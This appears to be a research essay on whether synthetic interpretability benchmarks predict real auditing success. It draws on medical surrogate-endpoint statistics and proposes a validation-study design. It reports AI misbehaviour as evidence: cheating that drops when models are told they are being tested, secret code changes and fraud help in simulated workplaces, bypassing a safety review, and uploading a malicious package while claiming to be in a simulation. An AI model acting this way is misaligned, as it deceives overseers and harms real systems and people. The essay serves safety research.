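A synthetic benchmark stands in for performance on real models, roughly as a surrogate endpoint in medical research stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, researchers can measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes, which takes years.

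The best-known warning comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, many doctors were prescribing drugs that suppressed the extra beats because they reasonably assumed this would save lives.

The CAST researchers first gave patients the drugs. If a patient's extra beats stopped or greatly decreased, the researchers randomly assigned that patient to a drug or a placebo. In 1991, Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

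Extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could also cause more dangerous rhythm disturbances, which a count of extra beats didn't capture. Similarly, greater overlap between features in synthetic data improved the reconstruction of Matching Pursuit SAEs but made their latents worse.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a good surrogate. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions:

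1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. For patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, the fourth condition is

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

where *f* is the probability distribution of the outcome, given what is on the right of the bar. The drugs in CAST failed this condition, because they endangered patients in a way that the number of extra beats didn't reflect.

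For interpretability, the treatment could be the choice of method, the surrogate could be the method's score on a synthetic benchmark, and the true outcome could be how well auditors do with the method on real models. The fourth condition would then require methods with equal synthetic scores to be equally useful in practice, however they work. Circuit discovery provides a counterexample, since the method called information flow routes tied with one version of EAP-IG in the planted network but did far worse on the same task in Gemma-2.

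The analogy with medical trials is weak in two places. Each patient in a trial has both a surrogate value and an outcome, so researchers can study how the two relate within a single treatment group, but a synthetic test case has no natural counterpart in which to observe the true outcome. The fourth condition, taken literally, would also rule out almost every benchmark. It is nearly impossible to confirm even in medicine, because a study that finds no remaining effect of treatment may be too small to detect one.

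### Predicting effects across many trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a less demanding test in 2000. Instead of asking whether a surrogate captures everything, they asked whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across many trials. In a simplified form of their method, αᵢ is the effect on the surrogate in trial *i*, βᵢ is the effect on the outcome, and researchers fit a line:

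βᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line explains. It measures how well the surrogate would forecast the result of a new trial, from 0 if the surrogate is useless to 1 if the forecast is perfect.

To apply this to interpretability, researchers could compare many new methods with a standard one across many models, recording the difference in scores on a synthetic benchmark (αᵢ) and on a real-model task (βᵢ). The scatter around a line fitted to these pairs would come partly from measurement noise and partly from how much each method's advantage depends on the setting.

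The fitted line would also show how large a synthetic lead must be to justify acting on it. Medical statisticians call the equivalent figure the surrogate threshold effect. As an invented example, suppose that real leads average half the synthetic lead and 95% of them fall within 0.08 of the prediction. A synthetic lead would then have to exceed 0.16 before researchers could be confident of any real lead. Matryoshka's F1 lead of 0.147 over BatchTopK on SynthSAEBench would fall just short.

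This approach suits interpretability better than Prentice's criteria because it tolerates an imperfect surrogate and measures how imperfect it is. But it needs many independent trials. When Buyse and colleagues had too few, they treated the hospitals within a trial as separate units. Interpretability researchers might treat each layer of a language model as a separate trial, but the layers all come from the same training run, so ten layers provide much less evidence than ten models.

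A surrogate endpoint may also predict outcomes for one class of drugs but not for another with a different mechanism. Similarly, a benchmark that predicts how well SAE architectures perform might be useless for activation oracles.

The most serious difference is that CAST counted deaths, an undisputed outcome, whereas the supposed true outcome on a real model is often another proxy metric, such as a SAEBench score. Even a trial-level R² of 1 might then mean little. A validation study should therefore measure something like an auditor's success at predicting or finding behaviour that researchers can check independently.

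### How many methods a test of transfer needs

Most existing comparisons include too few methods to show much. Suppose researchers rank five methods on a benchmark and on a real model, and find a rank correlation of 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, 10 show agreement or disagreement at least this strong, so the two-sided p-value is 0.083, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With five methods, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would fall below the cut-off, with a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017.

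With four methods, even a perfect match between two rankings gives a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. SynthSAEBench and SAEBench share four architectures, so no agreement between their rankings could have been significant on this test. Researchers who predicted agreement in advance could reasonably use a one-sided test, which halves the p-value, but a significant result would still show only that the agreement was better than chance.

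A benchmark that beats chance can still often rank the worse method higher. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a benchmark with a rank correlation of 0.5 ranks two randomly chosen methods correctly about two times in three, and one with a correlation of 0.8 does so about four times in five. A developer might therefore want evidence that the true correlation is above 0.5, not just above zero.

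The Fisher transformation, which makes the sampling error of a correlation easier to handle, gives the approximate number of methods required. It converts a correlation ρ into

z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]

For Spearman's correlation with *n* methods, the variance of *z* is about 1.06/(n − 3). An observed correlation of 0.8 becomes 1.099, and 0.5 becomes 0.549, so the gap between them is also about 0.549. To exclude 0.5 with 95% confidence, this gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors:

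1.96 × √(1.06/(n − 3)) ≤ 0.549

This gives n ≥ 16.5, so researchers would need 17 methods. The table shows the number required for other values. The approximation is rough for fewer than about ten methods.

| Observed correlation | Correlation to exclude | Methods needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 44 |

Planning for 17 methods is also optimistic. If the true correlation is 0.8, about half of studies that size will produce a lower estimate and fail to exclude 0.5. Researchers would need about 31 methods for an 80% chance of excluding 0.5.

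In the best existing comparison, seven circuit discovery methods have scores in both the planted network and Gemma-2, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two. The same formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.20 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with both no transfer and almost perfect transfer.

These calculations assume that the methods are independent, but variants of one architecture tend to succeed and fail together. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this kind of clustering. If *n* methods come in families of *m* variants, and *r* measures how similar the variants within a family are (from 0 to 1), then

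effective number of methods ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the correlation within families, *r*, is 0.8, twenty methods in five families of four count as about six independent methods. Similarly, the 35 SAEs in Chanin's audit of metrics cover only five architectures, so they would count as far fewer than 35 in a test of whether architectures keep their order.

There may not be 17 independent interpretability methods that do the same job. There are perhaps eight or ten broad families of methods, and some of them, such as steering and circuit discovery, answer different questions. Adding more models or tasks makes comparisons between existing methods more precise, but it provides little evidence of how well a benchmark will rank a new kind of method. For now, it may be more realistic to validate a benchmark for one narrow choice, such as whether to use an activation oracle or an SAE in a particular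 kind of audit.

### A design for a validation study

A study that could support safety decisions would need six things:

1. **Predictions registered in advance.** Before anyone runs the methods on the real models, the researchers publish the synthetic ranking, the size of the leads they expect to persist, the tuning budget for each method and the result that would count as failure.
2. **Several generators and training recipes.** The synthetic ranking should come from generators with different structures, including some hidden from developers. Model organisms should learn each behaviour in several ways, because the training recipe can change how well each method finds it. As Szablewski and colleagues did, the builders should match how often each organism shows the behaviour.
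3. **Natural behaviours.** The real-model cases should include behaviours that nobody planted and that researchers later confirmed without using the tools under test, for instance by editing prompts or finding a fault in the training data.
4. **Black-box baselines.** The same investigator should attempt each case with the transcript alone. Another baseline should be able to sample more of the model's responses, up to the cost of running the tool, since an auditor could spend the money on that instead.
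5. **Negative controls.** Some models should have gone through similar finetuning without learning the behaviour, to measure false alarms. In other runs, the investigator should receive the tool's output for a different transcript. If it does just as well, the real output isn't helping.
6. **Frontier-scale models.** A ranking that holds for models with a few billion parameters may not hold for the much larger ones that prompt most safety decisions.

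The main outcome would be uplift, the difference between an investigator's success with a tool and without it. If an auditor wants to rely on the tool's silence, the study must also estimate the detection rate, and that needs a surprisingly large number of cases. If a tool finds the problem in all *n* of *n* independent cases, its true miss rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

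To show that the miss rate is below 10%, an auditor needs 29 natural cases without a miss. Those cases may not resemble the problem the auditor is worried about, and a formula can't be used to check whether they do.

### Which parts researchers could run now

Researchers could run most of this on open models today. Registering predictions is free, and Szablewski and colleagues have released their model organisms, training data and code. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a full CHIVE investigation of one natural behaviour costs about $1 to $2, and they have released investigations of five open models. Most of the behaviours are harmless, but some are closer to what an auditor would look for. In one case, an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold" caused a model to help an employee secretly bypass a safety review.

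Only the developer and those it gives access to can test the methods on a closed frontier model. Anthropic could do much of this with existing material. It could repeat the Mythos 5.1 analysis without the autoencoder and include transcripts that monitoring hadn't flagged. It could also use the tool's findings to make predictions about edited versions of the transcripts, record those predictions, and then run the edited versions.

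A recent experiment shows how white-box findings about evaluation awareness could be checked against behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The Fable and Mythos versions share the same weights, so this result agrees with the white-box scores, which also indicated greater evaluation awareness in the newer model. The support is weak because two models would fall in the same order half the time by chance, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Telling a model about a test may also affect it differently from its own suspicion that it is being tested. Repeating the experiment across a dozen models and many tasks would properly test the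 white-box scores.

Natural cases of more serious misbehaviour also exist, but they are scarce. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe models that secretly changed code or helped users commit fraud in simulated workplaces. The researchers constructed these workplaces but did not train the models to misbehave, so these cases fall somewhere between planted and natural.

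The cybersecurity incidents are the most serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which a model broke into a real system. If a tool identified the problem in all four, its miss rate could still be as high as 53%. Even that figure is optimistic, because all four cases happened in tests from the same outside partner and so aren't really independent.

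One of the four also shows why confirmed cases of natural deception are hard to obtain. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic considers its actions consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions. This weakens the stated belief as an excuse, but it doesn't establish what the model believed in the original run.

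To confirm deception, researchers would need to show that the model represented the truth and said something else in order to mislead. Behaviour can prove that a statement was false, but the best evidence of what the model represented may come from interpretability tools. If so, researchers can't use that evidence to test those tools. They can partly avoid this circularity. With the invented game results, for example, they could ask the model in a fresh conversation whether it can run code. If it reliably says no, it has the relevant knowledge, though it may not have used it when it made the claim.

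Confirmed cases are also a biased sample, because they include only the cases that someone found. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one of the four incidents. A tool that detects every known case of deception might still miss kinds that nobody has noticed. Model organisms help here because their builders know about every planted behaviour, including those that all the methods miss. This is a good reason to keep planted cases in the design even if many natural ones become available.

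### When a decision can't wait

One could object that this standard is too strict. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and a careful validation study could easily take longer than the time between those releases. Ignoring interpretability until the study is complete would discard evidence about internal states that the CHIVE researchers say no other method can provide. It would also mean relying more on behavioural tests, which nobody has validated against natural deception either, and which become less trustworthy as models get better at recognising them.

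A warning from an unvalidated tool can justify further investigation or a delayed release, because people can check the warning and a false alarm does limited harm. The absence of a warning shouldn't lower the estimated risk until researchers know how often the tool detects natural problems. Developers can apply this rule immediately, and it excludes only the evidence most likely to mislead them.

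Drug regulation has a similar compromise. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run further trials, and the agency can withdraw the approval if those trials don't confirm the benefit. In 2008 it approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because the drug delayed tumour growth. It revoked that approval in 2011, after later trials found a smaller delay and no evidence that patients lived longer. A developer could likewise use an interpretability tool provisionally while committing to publish a transcript-only comparison and a validation study by a set date.

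Under the asymmetric rule, people will learn to ignore alarms if a tool raises too many. Nobody could halt a release over every transcript that shows signs of evaluation awareness when 43% of them do. A developer under commercial pressure might also prefer tools that rarely raise an alarm, so it should choose the tools and define what counts as a warning before seeing the results.

Developers also rarely reach final risk judgements by applying a fixed rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low, but describes Anthropic's marginal risk assessments as "a function of vibes". Developers could show how interpretability affected a risk rating by stating what rating they would have given without it. If the rating would have been the same, the interpretability findings are useful background and needn't meet a high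 standard. If it would have been higher, the developer is relying on the tools for reassurance and should be able to show how often the tools find problems that nobody planted.
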